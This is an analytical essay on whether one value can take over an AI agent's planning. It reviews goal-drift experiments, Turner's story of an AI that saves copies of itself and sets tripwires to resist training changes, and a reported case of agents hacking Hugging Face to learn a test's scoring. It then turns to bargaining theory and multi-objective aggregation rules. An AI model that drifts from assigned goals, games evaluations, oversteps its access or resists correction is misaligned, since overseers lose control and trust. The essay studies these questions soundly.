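The evidence is thin in other ways too. The study ran each task ten times per model, but its examples are clear failures picked out by hand, and it reports no overall failure rate. Some runs succeeded throughout. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with bare numbers, so the study can't show how failures change as ability grows. Language models with room to reason might notice a six-figure penalty.

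### Goal drift

Work on goal drift comes closer to testing the effect of ability. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each available share served only one of the two goals. News reports and emails from colleagues then pressed the model towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much less of its budget the model puts into shares that serve its assigned goal than it does without pressure. If that portion falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

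When the goal was stated plainly, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the model that this was its only goal greatly reduced the drift. While designing the messages, the researchers noticed that appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest worked better than blunt demands. For example, an email saying that the fund could help pensioners by seeking profit worked better than one that simply insisted on profit. This suggests that values from training were competing with the goal the model had just received, although the researchers did not test this separately.

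Another test examined whether an agent would come to treat a means as a permanent end. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell all the wrong ones. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying new ones.

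Most of the drift went away when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token of the same total length, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the model's own replies with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The models seem to have been copying their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

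*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. These kept almost perfectly to the profit goal through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not. But when newer models took over simulations in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal after the handover. Models that reason before answering resisted better, though some recognised the right goal and still failed to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

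Unclear instructions may explain part of the failure. GPT-5-mini drifted when the researchers did not state explicitly that the budget included shares the fund already held, and stopped drifting when they did. Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through by rewriting the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons first switched to the new one. Early results from a simulated emergency room suggest that how much drift a model inherits depends heavily on the task.

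In these tests, abler models and models that reason were generally less likely to let a recent habit displace an assigned goal. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the takeover argument predicts, and it resembles the finding that foresight helps people resist a drug. But when a model sticks to profit and ignores every email about emissions, the test can't show whether it is obeying the researchers, who told it to behave this way, or whether the value of profit has captured its planner. Arike and colleagues also note that they studied only goals given in a prompt, and that goals acquired in training may behave differently.

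### Coherence and scale

If one value were taking over as models improved, their choices should become easier to describe with a single goal. *Utility Engineering* found something like this by repeatedly asking language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value more closely and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

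A single scale can combine many values, so growing consistency is as compatible with values merging as with one value taking over. The choices were also about imaginary outcomes described in a sentence or two, and *Sparks of Rationality* found much less consistency in models' answers about delayed rewards.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found evidence that points the other way. It divided models' errors into a systematic part, which goes in the same direction across repeated attempts, and a random part, which varies between attempts. A robot captured by Results would fail systematically by ignoring every injury, whereas a confused robot might fetch the first-aid kit one day and wander off the next. The random share of models' errors grew as they reasoned and acted for longer. In several settings, larger models' errors were also less systematic than smaller models'.

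This counts against the idea that current models fail mainly by pursuing one hidden goal with growing persistence. But the random share of the error can grow without the systematic part shrinking. If the systematic error stays at 4 while the random error grows from 1 to 4, the random share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but the model still errs as much in the same direction as before.

Averaging over many attempts can also hide single-mindedness. Suppose a model has to divide units between two objectives, and it gives them all to the first in half its runs and all to the second in the other half. On average it divides them evenly, so this method would attribute all of its error to chance. But one objective would have shut out the other in every run, as it did in the runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe. To detect takeover, researchers need to look at individual runs as well as averages.

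Incidents outside experiments are harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is weak evidence about the agents' values, because they were still working on the test they had been given. An agent that never cared about staying within bounds would also behave just like one whose concern for the score had suppressed that care. To tell which kind of agent these were, investigators would need to know how they behaved when nothing was at stake.

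### An agent built to balance seven values

Designers can also write several values into an agent instead of waiting for training to produce them. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent that lives in a simulated home and decides for itself what to do. Its seven values, which include physical security, pleasure, achievement and looking after the home, come from the ten in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The researchers dropped power, along with tradition and universalism, because they saw no place for it in the life of one agent at home, though a planner might have served a desire for power more than any other value.

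A language model proposes goals for the agent, such as a tidy kitchen, and then criticises them. A conventional planning program works out the actions needed to reach each goal, or reports that it can't be reached. The language model's proposals and criticism both aim to increase the same total, which multiplies the gain for each value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose tidying gains 5 for looking after the home, with a weight of 0.2, and reading gains 2 for enrichment, with a weight of 0.8. Tidying then scores 1 and reading scores 1.6, so the agent reads. The scoring gives less credit for repeating similar actions, so that the agent doesn't keep cleaning a table that is already clean.

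Zhang and colleagues report that ValuePlanner resolved conflicts between its values and behaved coherently over long periods, while agents that only followed instructions or reacted to needs did not. They judged this partly by their own measures, such as how much value the agent accumulated, which favours an agent built to maximise it.

The design shows that several values can share one planner without any of them taking it over. But the planning program can't affect the weights, and they don't change with experience. If looking after the home produced the most successful plans for a month, its weight would still be 0.2. In an agent that learns, those successes could strengthen the value that led to them.

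## Whether a balance of values keeps itself stable

An agent that learns lacks the fixed weights that keep ValuePlanner's values in balance, but it may be able to predict that one of its values will weaken and act to prevent it. The takeover argument assumes that nothing restores a losing value's influence, so an agent that protected its own values would be a counterexample.

### Guarding against drift

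In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines an AI that comes to understand how training changes it. Its diamond value then weighs against any plan that would leave the AI caring less about diamonds, because it would then make fewer of them. For the same reason, a father would refuse a pill that would make him indifferent to his children, even if he expected a pleasant life afterwards.

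The threat in Turner's story is a drive for power. Power helps with so many tasks that continued training keeps strengthening this drive relative to the AI's other values. The AI could protect those values in ways that a person worried about a new job making her greedy could not. It could save copies of itself and set tripwires that restore an old copy if its values shift too far. It could also cap how strongly each value can activate, test updates on an isolated copy, or cancel a bad update by briefly setting its learning rate to zero.

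These remedies require an AI that can read and rewrite itself and influence its own training. Until the AI can do this, its drive for power may grow unchecked for a long time. Turner presents the story as plausible fiction, not as a forecast.

### The values handshake

Values can also interfere with one another without drift. Turner's AI has one value for acquiring diamonds and another for seeing them. If some diamonds are nearby, it may go to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired the 100 first, it could still look at the nearby ones afterwards. A policy of acquiring first and looking later would serve both values better, so both would bid for it, and adopting it would be a values handshake.

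Turner gave a more familiar example in a later exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory. A man who cares about dogs and diamonds daydreams about dogs at work and does worse in life overall. Suppose the daydreams take two hours of an eight-hour day. Without them, he could finish the same work in six hours, then spend one extra hour with his dogs and one looking for diamonds.

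Wei Dai asked whether an agent with many values would end up maximising a single utility function, either as a compromise or because one value or coalition had overpowered the rest. Turner thought many such agents would, but he considered this a mild claim. The agent would judge any proposed utility function by its existing values, so it would reject one it expected to fill half the universe with crude imitations of dogs and the other half with crude imitations of diamonds. Turner also expected the agent to make itself consistent mainly in situations it was likely to meet, since planning for every strange case would waste computation.

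Wei Dai replied that the separate values might not be very intelligent, so the agent could choose a bad function by mistake. Competition might also force AIs to become single-minded optimisers before they were ready. The first point seriously threatens stability, because Turner's safeguard works only against results that the agent foresees. Once the agent has replaced its old values with the joint policy, it would have no separate values left to oppose a mistake in that policy.

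### Values that drop out

Only the values active at the time take part in Turner's handshake. He lists as an open question how to ensure that the diamond value can prevent other values from removing it. He suspects that a very weak value might never connect to the AI's planning or its picture of itself. The AI could then plan a change that removed the value without any bid against it.

A value can lose influence even when no other value competes with it. Suppose an AI thinks of itself as a robot and then discovers that it runs on many computers in a server farm. Turner asks whether its value for being near diamonds would still activate, since it would no longer be clear what "near" meant.

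Early training may also create an imbalance before any handshake between values. One commenter on the story suggested that successful parts of a network might take over material from unsuccessful parts, which would then have less and less to build on. The commenter thought very large networks might instead strengthen every useful tendency at once.

Turner also describes an "internal coup", in which some values suddenly bid for a rapid change in the balance and the AI carries it out by modifying itself. An AI that can cap its drive for power can just as easily cap its concern for people. Self-modification therefore doesn't in itself favour stability, and much depends on which values are strong and active when the AI first becomes able to modify itself.

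### What a bargain depends on

Bargaining theory, which economists developed for people and firms, gives a way to check what a handshake would preserve. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who both gain from agreeing. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

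Suppose that the laboratory robot has no joint policy and wastes 20 steps of every 100 by starting towards an injured technician and turning back. Results gets 50 useful steps and Help gets 30. A joint policy would avoid the waste. If it gives x steps to Results and the rest to Help, the product of the gains is

(x − 50)(70 − x)

This is largest when x is 60, so Results gets 60 steps and Help gets 40. Each gains 10.

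Suppose better planning has raised Results's fallback to 70 and reduced Help's to 10. The same calculation gives Results 80 steps and Help 20. The handshake still benefits both values, but it preserves the existing imbalance. If the room is empty, Results can have all 100 steps without an agreement, so a bargain would gain nothing and Help gets no steps.

### When a promise is not credible

A bargain also has to survive changes in the parties' strength. War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Powell argues that they may still fight if the balance of power is about to shift, because neither can commit to keeping a promise.

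Suppose two sides divide a pie worth 1 in every period, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. The stream of pies is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Either side can fight for the stream, with a chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength. One side has half the strength now but will have only a tenth from the next period on.

The whole stream of pies is worth 10, so if the declining side fights now, it can expect half of that, or 5, less the cost of fighting. To avoid a fight, the rising side can offer all of the current pie, worth 1, and a share of later ones. But from the next period it could win nine-tenths of the stream by fighting, worth 9, so it would break any promise that left it with less. The most it can credibly promise from then on is 10 − 9 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Its best credible offer is therefore 1.9, so the declining side fights, even though an even split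 forever would have been worth 5 to each side.

When fighting is more damaging, it is less attractive. The rising side's promises are also more credible, because it would gain less by breaking them.

| Share of the pies that fighting destroys | Value of fighting now | Best credible offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The declining side fights only if fighting destroys less than about 24 per cent.

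The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose that fighting destroys 10 per cent of the pie, and that the declining side's strength falls from a half to a tenth in four equal steps. The rising side can now credibly offer the whole pie in each of the first four periods and 0.19 per period afterwards. That offer is worth about 4.7 to the declining side, more than the 4.5 it would get from fighting, so a deal is possible.

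But the balance can shift even in peace. Powell describes a model by James Fearon in which the sides divide territory that gives them strength. In each period the rising side takes a little more, just enough to leave the other side indifferent between fighting and giving way. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the discount factor is again 0.9, and fighting costs the declining side 1. The rising side then takes one percentage point more in each period, and the declining side goes from half the territory to a tenth in 40 periods without a fight.

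Planning time may strengthen whichever value it is spent on. If the robot spends more time planning experiments, it may become better at planning them, which gives Results a stronger claim on the next hour of planning. Help could lose nearly all its influence this way without any sudden takeover.

### What acting first would mean for a value

The drinker who makes good plans in the morning and breaks them in the afternoon faces much the same problem as Powell's declining state. He could promise himself a single drink, but he may not keep to it in the afternoon. So he pours the whole bottle away in the morning and loses the one drink he might have enjoyed.

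Turner's drift prevention fits the same pattern. If training is strengthening an AI's drive for power, the AI is most likely to succeed in limiting that drive by acting early, while its other values have the most influence. To outside observers, this could look exactly like one value taking over the AI's planning. They would have to know which values gained influence and which lost it to tell the difference.

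Powell also considers advantages from striking first. Suppose a side's chance of winning rises by f if it attacks and falls by f if the other side attacks. If both sides are very patient and fighting destroys a share d of what is at stake, peace breaks down when 2f(1 − d) exceeds d. When d is 10 per cent, an f of 6 percentage points is enough. A value that is active while its rivals are inactive has a much larger advantage, because no other value competes with it.

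The burden of keeping the peace can also lead to conflict. In another of Powell's arguments, a state may attack because deterring its enemy for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Similarly, a man who resists the biscuits in his kitchen every evening may decide to stop buying them. If resisting lowers his utility by 0.1 each day and his daily discount factor is 0.9, a lasting solution is worth up to 1 to him.

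### Where the comparison fails

States cannot bind themselves to an agreement, but an agent that can rewrite itself may be able to. If it replaced its competing values with one fixed policy, neither side would remain to break the agreement. This is the best answer to Powell's problem, but the agent would have to make the change before the balance shifted, using the same abilities that make a coup possible.

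A short-sighted value also gains little from acting early. With a discount factor of 0.5, the whole stream of pies is worth 2, and fighting is worth at most 1 to the declining side. The best credible offer is worth at least 1.1, so the declining side accepts the whole pie today and has little influence afterwards. Help is closer to this short-sighted value than to Powell's patient states.

A value also doesn't need influence for its own sake, only as a means to what it aims at. If injured technicians delayed experiments, Results alone might lead the robot to fetch the first-aid kit. The technicians would then get their bandages even if Help lost all control of the planner, as long as helping them remained useful for research.

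Powell's argument may be incomplete even as an account of war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The same question applies to a coup inside an agent. If training keeps rewarding the pursuit of power, an AI that weakened its drive for power once would have to do so again, unless it also changed its training.

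### A parliament of values

Rules for sharing power might protect an agent's values if promises between them are unreliable. Philosophers have proposed such rules for the related problem of what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. He developed the idea with the philosopher Toby Ord and called it a kind of metaphor that was "a bit under-determined".

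*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea of a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and a random draw decides the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A theory with 10 per cent of the delegates therefore always has some power, whereas under majority voting a group with 51 per cent could win every time. The majority has a reason to compromise because it could lose the draw.

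In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman choosing dinner gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts both, and 20 per cent to one that forbids pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, which hardly any delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

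A parliament also prevents a theory from gaining power through inflated stakes. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in one theory, which scores two options 10 and 1, and 10 per cent confident in another, which scores them 1 and 10. Weighting the scores by confidence gives totals of 9.1 and 1.9, so the person chooses the first option. If the less likely theory's scores were multiplied by 100, the totals would be 19 and 100.9, and the person would choose the second. In the parliament, that theory would still have 10 of the 100 delegates.

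Giving an agent's values seats in a parliament would help when their bids have no common scale. Somebody or something would still have to allocate the seats. Moral theories get seats according to how much credence a person gives them, but no such measure exists for values. If seats depended on how strongly reinforcement had built up each value, any drift in the values would change the parliament too.

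Newberry and Ord also point out that if the delegates vote on one decision at a time, they may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. The delegates would then be working at cross purposes, the problem Turner's handshake is supposed to remove. A single vote on all the decisions of a lifetime would solve this in principle, but nobody could work out the result.

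They also suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. This avoids absurd outcomes while keeping the incentive to compromise. This belief would be hard to maintain in an agent whose values all depend on one accurate world model, because the planner would soon predict the real rule.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the same idea. Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. It resists exaggeration without any voting, because multiplying all of one party's scores by 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the best agreement unchanged. But with only two options, it also ignores real differences in how much each party has at stake.

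### Fair shares and coalitions

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, has a more general argument against adding up interests, which he calls geometric rationality. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and form a joint agent that maximizes the sum of their shares, weighted 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. The agent gives Alice the whole cake. If it instead raises their shares to the powers 0.6 and 0.4 and maximizes the product, it gives Alice 60 per cent and Bob 40.

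Garrabrant also rejects the independence axiom, one of the standard rules of rational choice. An agent that follows these rules must like at least one of two outcomes as much as a coin toss between them. But if the cake could not be divided, Alice and Bob might prefer a toss because it is fair. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to value fairness because of an earlier agreement. Otherwise, whoever lost the toss would have a reason to break the deal, as in Powell's problem.

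*Coalitional agency*, by Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, builds on this. Ngo treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that try to preserve themselves while the whole agent tries to simplify its goals. He expects the result to depend heavily on where the agent started. A simple goal could keep a good deal of influence beside much cleverer ones because it gained that influence early, as Ngo thinks his childhood goals still affect what he does. In his account, an agent has a single overriding goal in the extreme case where the pressure to simplify outweighs everything else.

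Ngo acknowledges that it is unclear what would make the agreements binding, since a later, cleverer version of the agent may find an old promise burdensome and foolish. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones, so self-trust benefits every version. This argument is strongest for an agent that still has important promises to make, because one that had just become strong enough to secure everything it wanted would lose little by breaking its promises.

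He also looks for procedures in which each party does best by following the rules honestly, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice. Another such procedure gives each goal sole control over one type of decision. In the robot, Help could decide what to do about injuries and Results could decide the rest. But if the rest included the shifts, the robot would work at night and Help would have almost nothing to decide.

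A critic argued that such coalitions are unstable because the members might pick a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would waste most of the gains from cooperation. He compared the coalitions to countries, which often fall into dictatorship but are then overtaken by countries that have not. That comparison depends on competition, so it is less reassuring about a single powerful agent with no rivals.

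Ngo's picture also differs from shard theory, in which most values have no plans of their own and could not defend themselves in this way. He grants that the assumption is less plausible for simpler parts of a mind. The weak, narrow values that most need protection may therefore be the least able to join the coalition.

### When balance returns and when it tips

Whether an imbalance corrects itself depends largely on the source of the correction. Let s be Results's share of the influence over the robot's plans, with Help holding the rest. Suppose that in each round of planning, successful plans raise s by 0.1 × s(1 − s) and Help's bids lower it by 0.08 × s(1 − s), so the effect of the bids shrinks as Help's own share, 1 − s, shrinks. The net change is 0.02 × s(1 − s), which is positive for every s between 0 and 1. Results's share goes from half to nine-tenths in about 110 rounds and keeps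 growing.

Stronger resistance does not produce a balance here. If the 0.08 were 0.12, Help would take over at the same speed.

Now suppose a tripwire corrects the robot instead. Each round, it removes a fifth of any excess in s above 0.6, however weak Help has become. Results then settles at about 0.70, as long as both values start with some influence. If the pressure from successful plans were three times as strong, Results would settle at about 0.82.

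A balance of values lasts when the correction doesn't weaken along with the value it protects. The correction could come from the agent's own tripwires, from people who object to its behaviour, or from needs that return whatever it plans. For example, a drinker's sister may keep telephoning even when he has stopped thinking about her. The balance tips when each value has only its own bids to defend it, when a sudden gain in ability makes the correction too slow, or when one value can change the agent while the others are inactive.

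The dominant value must also be unable to change the correction. If the robot could edit its own tripwire in an empty room, Results would favour raising the threshold, because that would allow more experiments. If the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the tripwire would still work as designed, but Results would settle at about 93 per cent of the influence.

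## Combining objectives so that none swamps the others

The robot's tripwire protected Help only while Results could not raise the tripwire's threshold. A designer could instead build the protection into the aggregation function, the rule that turns a plan's scores on several objectives into one score. So far the robot has added up its bids, which lets a high enough score on one objective make up for complete failure on another.

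### Three plans

Suppose the robot's planner finds plan A, which scores 100 for results and 0 for help, and plan B, which scores 40 and 10. After an upgrade it also finds plan C, which scores 10,000 and 0. The robot could rank the plans by the sum of their scores, by the sum of ln(1 + score), or by the lower of the two scores.

| Rule | Plan A (100, 0) | Plan B (40, 10) | Plan C (10,000, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
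| Sum | 100 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Sum of ln(1 + score) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The summed score ranks plan A above plan B. Giving Help a weight above 6 would put B ahead of A, but B needs a weight above 996 to beat plan C, and a better planner might find a plan that outscores B even at that weight.

The logarithm ranks B above A because it shrinks large scores much more than small ones. But it has no ceiling, so enough results can still swamp any amount of help. C beats B, as does any other plan with no help and more than 450 results. Under the plain sum, 50 results would be enough.

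The length of the delay depends on which other plans the planner finds. Under the logarithm, giving up a help score of 10 raises the total score only if it multiplies the results score, plus one, by more than 11. If the upgraded planner also found a plan with 5,000 results and 10 help, that plan would score 10.9 and beat C. The agent will therefore keep choosing plans that include help as long as better planning improves them about as much as the plans that leave it out.

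A score with a ceiling gives firmer protection. The function 1 − e^(−score) never exceeds 1, so B scores almost 2, A and C score about 1, and no plan that leaves out help can catch up. Taking the minimum score also keeps B on top, however many results the planner can find. Both rules work by ignoring large gains, which has its own drawbacks.

### One reward or several

Many designers use a weighted sum because standard reinforcement learning needs a single number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its related abilities. They thought a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives. One of their examples is an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build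 a corporation.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents need vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4, and at least one of the other plans totals 5 or more. Adding up ln(1 + score) for each objective instead selects the compromise, which totals 3.2 while the other plans total 2.4 each.

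This argument counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, since a minimum is also a single number. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent some strict priorities, such as a rule that even the smallest gain in help outweighs any gain in results. That is true when scores vary continuously, but a designer with a short list of plans could number them in order of preference.

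The more practical difficulty is that learning methods add up rewards over time. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a curved rule breaks this addition. If the robot gets one result in each of 100 steps, applying the logarithm to the total gives 4.6. Applying it at each step and adding up the values gives 69.3, and this sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the logarithm no longer compresses large totals. To apply the rule properly, the robot must keep a running total for each objective, which it can't do if it receives only one combined reward.

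Separate numbers also help people see what an agent has traded away. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that destroys a vase. An engineer with one combined value learns only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451, but with separate values might learn that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent. In the laboratory, someone could notice Help's score falling towards zero while the total still rose.

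Vamplew and colleagues also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses all available resources to make paperclips. Vector rewards don't remove this danger by themselves, because the agent still needs a rule for choosing between plans, and a designer could choose a rule that adds the rewards together.

### Scoring each episode or the average

A designer who has chosen a curved rule must also decide when to apply it. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria. If R is the list of total rewards from one episode, such as a day's work, and f is the rule, an agent can maximise either

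E[f(R)] or f(E[R])

where E stands for the average over many episodes. The formula on the left scores each episode and then averages the scores. The formula on the right averages the rewards and then scores the average. For a weighted sum they are equal.

Suppose the robot can either follow the compromise plan (4, 4) every day or toss a coin each morning to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The coin gives an average of 5 for each objective, so if the robot takes the minimum of the averages, the coin scores 5 and the compromise scores 4. If it takes the minimum for each day instead, the compromise scores higher, because the coin scores 0 every day.

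Hayes and colleagues use medical treatment as an example of when to score each outcome separately, since a patient cares about her own result and not the average over all patients. A commuter, by contrast, may reasonably care about average cost and comfort over a month. An injured technician is like the patient. If the robot scored averages, it could ignore her today because it helped somebody else generously last week.

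### Soft maximin

Maximin chooses the plan whose lowest score on any objective is highest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested rules that fall between maximin and a plain sum. Each rule transforms the score x on every objective and adds up the results.

| Rule | Transformed score | Ceiling on gains |
|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x) | none |
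| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | 1 |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | none |
| SEBA | x for the main objective, −x² for a safety objective that is never above 0 | none on the main objective |

These rules penalise losses heavily. Under SFELLA, a score of −1 on one objective cancels a gain of about 4.6 on another, while a score of −3 cancels a gain of about 194 million. The result therefore depends heavily on which outcome the designer scores as zero. In plan C the robot neglects the technician and Help scores 0. If the designer had scored neglect as −3, SFELLA would give C a total of −9.9, and B would score much higher.

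Smith and colleagues compared the rules in four small grid worlds, where an agent had a main objective and a penalty for side effects. In one, for example, the quickest good route led through doors that the agent should close behind it. The researchers judged the agents by a separate measure that the agents never saw. They included a plain sum and a threshold rule, which gives priority to avoiding side effects up to a set level and then maximises the main objective. These are the average scores after training:

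| Task | Sum | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bottles that break | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Moving a box (Sokoban) | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |
| Carrying bottles that don't break | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold rule during training on every task except Sokoban, where it did much worse and never caught up. In Sokoban, the agent had to move a box out of its way without pushing it irreversibly into a corner. With a side-effect penalty ten times as large, SFELLA also scored 40.

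In the task with doors, multiplying the main reward by 100 did not affect SFELLA's final score, so the compression protected the smaller objective. But when the researchers divided the side-effect penalty by 100, every rule's score fell to 25, the same as the plain sum's.

In another experiment, an agent moved between a source of food and a source of drink, and using either one ran down the other. An agent that added the two rewards settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for moving. Agents using SFELLA, or a bounded rule equivalent to ELA, alternated between them. The researchers then added gold, which never ran down, and raised its value in stages to 16 times the original. In the last 5,000 steps, the SFELLA agent spent 258 steps on gold and the bounded rule's agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent collected far more gold but lost a little food and drink.

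Smith and colleagues count this as an advantage, and the trade was a good one given what the agent gained and gave up. But the responsiveness that drew the agent to the gold is why C ranks above B. The worlds were also tiny, with two or three objectives, and the researchers did not test what happens as an agent's planning improves.

### Several rewards for one language model

SFELLA works best when scores lie roughly between −3 and 3, so the designer may need to rescale them first. Language model developers face a similar problem when they reward correct answers, short answers and the right format together. They often add the rewards and train with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. *Decomposer* (2026), on training a model to turn music into programs, warns that a reward whose scores vary widely can then dominate the total, whatever weights the designer intended.

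Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed rescaling each reward separately before adding. For reward k, an answer gets

Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

where rₖ is the answer's reward, and μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of that reward over all the answers to the question. The method then adds up the Aₖ and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Treating the robot's three plans as three answers to one question shows the effect before this last step:

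| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then rescale (GRPO) | −0.57 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Rescale, then add (GDPO) | −1.15 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

GRPO would train the robot away from B about as strongly as from A. GDPO would encourage B and C almost equally, even if C scored a million, because rescaling limits how far one answer can stand out from a small group. But rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. The GDPO figures would be exactly the same if the help scores were 10, 10.01 and 10 instead of 0, 10 and 0.

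Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, their smallest model answered 29.8 per cent of the hard competition problems in AIME correctly, and 91.5 per cent of its answers were over the limit. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent. GDPO cut that share to 6.5 per cent, with accuracy at 29.4 per cent. GDPO's gain over GRPO is large, but most of it comes from avoiding damage that the length reward had caused.

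Gains were smaller when the models learned to use software tools. Average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent for one model and from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent for a larger one. Other groups have since adopted GDPO. For example, *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it for designing molecules, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for answering questions with a search engine.

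The rewards improved at different rates even when they were on the same scale. With both methods, the smallest model reached nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, regardless of the weights.

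They got better results by giving the length reward only for correct answers. This change raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent it scored before training, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Rewarding the robot for results only on days when it had helped everyone who needed it would work similarly.

Another option is to cap the less important reward. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a search agent earns up to 1 for its answer and up to 0.25 for finding useful information. A perfect answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one. But the bonus can still change which of two partly correct answers scores higher, since an answer worth 0.6 with the full bonus beats one worth 0.8 without it.

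### When the worst-served objective decides

Taking the minimum protects the lowest-scoring objective by letting its score alone determine a plan's rank. Suppose the planner finds plan D, with 10,000 results and 9.9 help. The minimum still ranks B first, although B has 9,960 fewer results and only 0.1 more help. A rule with a ceiling can make nearly the same choice, because 40 results are already worth almost the maximum.

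The minimum also depends on units. If the robot counted results in thousands, B would score 0.04 for results, and that would become its lowest score. Rescaling can correct for this only if the designer knows how the objectives compare.

An objective that the robot can't improve causes a different problem. On a quiet day nobody needs help, so if Help scores 0, every plan has a minimum of 0 and the rule ranks useful plans no higher than useless ones. To avoid this, the designer would have to score Help as fully satisfied whenever nobody is hurt.

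An objective that every action harms is worse. If the robot also valued silence, scoring any movement −20 and standing still 0, choosing the action with the highest minimum score would keep it standing beside the bleeding technician. Silence would control the agent because it was the hardest value to satisfy.

Smith and colleagues call this kind of outcome "decision paralysis" and expect it to become more likely as designers add objectives. It may have affected their threshold rule in the task with breakable bottles, where an agent carrying two bottles could not put one down and would not risk finishing the delivery. They suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its curved rule blocks the action a plain sum would favor and the agent has no other usable plan. This works only if someone is available and the delay does little harm.

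Softer rules avoid paralysis by letting a large gain outweigh a small loss, but then the robot could choose plan C again. A threshold is a reasonable compromise when people can say how much is enough. If Help had strict priority up to a score of 9, the robot would choose D over B and would still reject C. But somebody has to set the right threshold for every objective, and that gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

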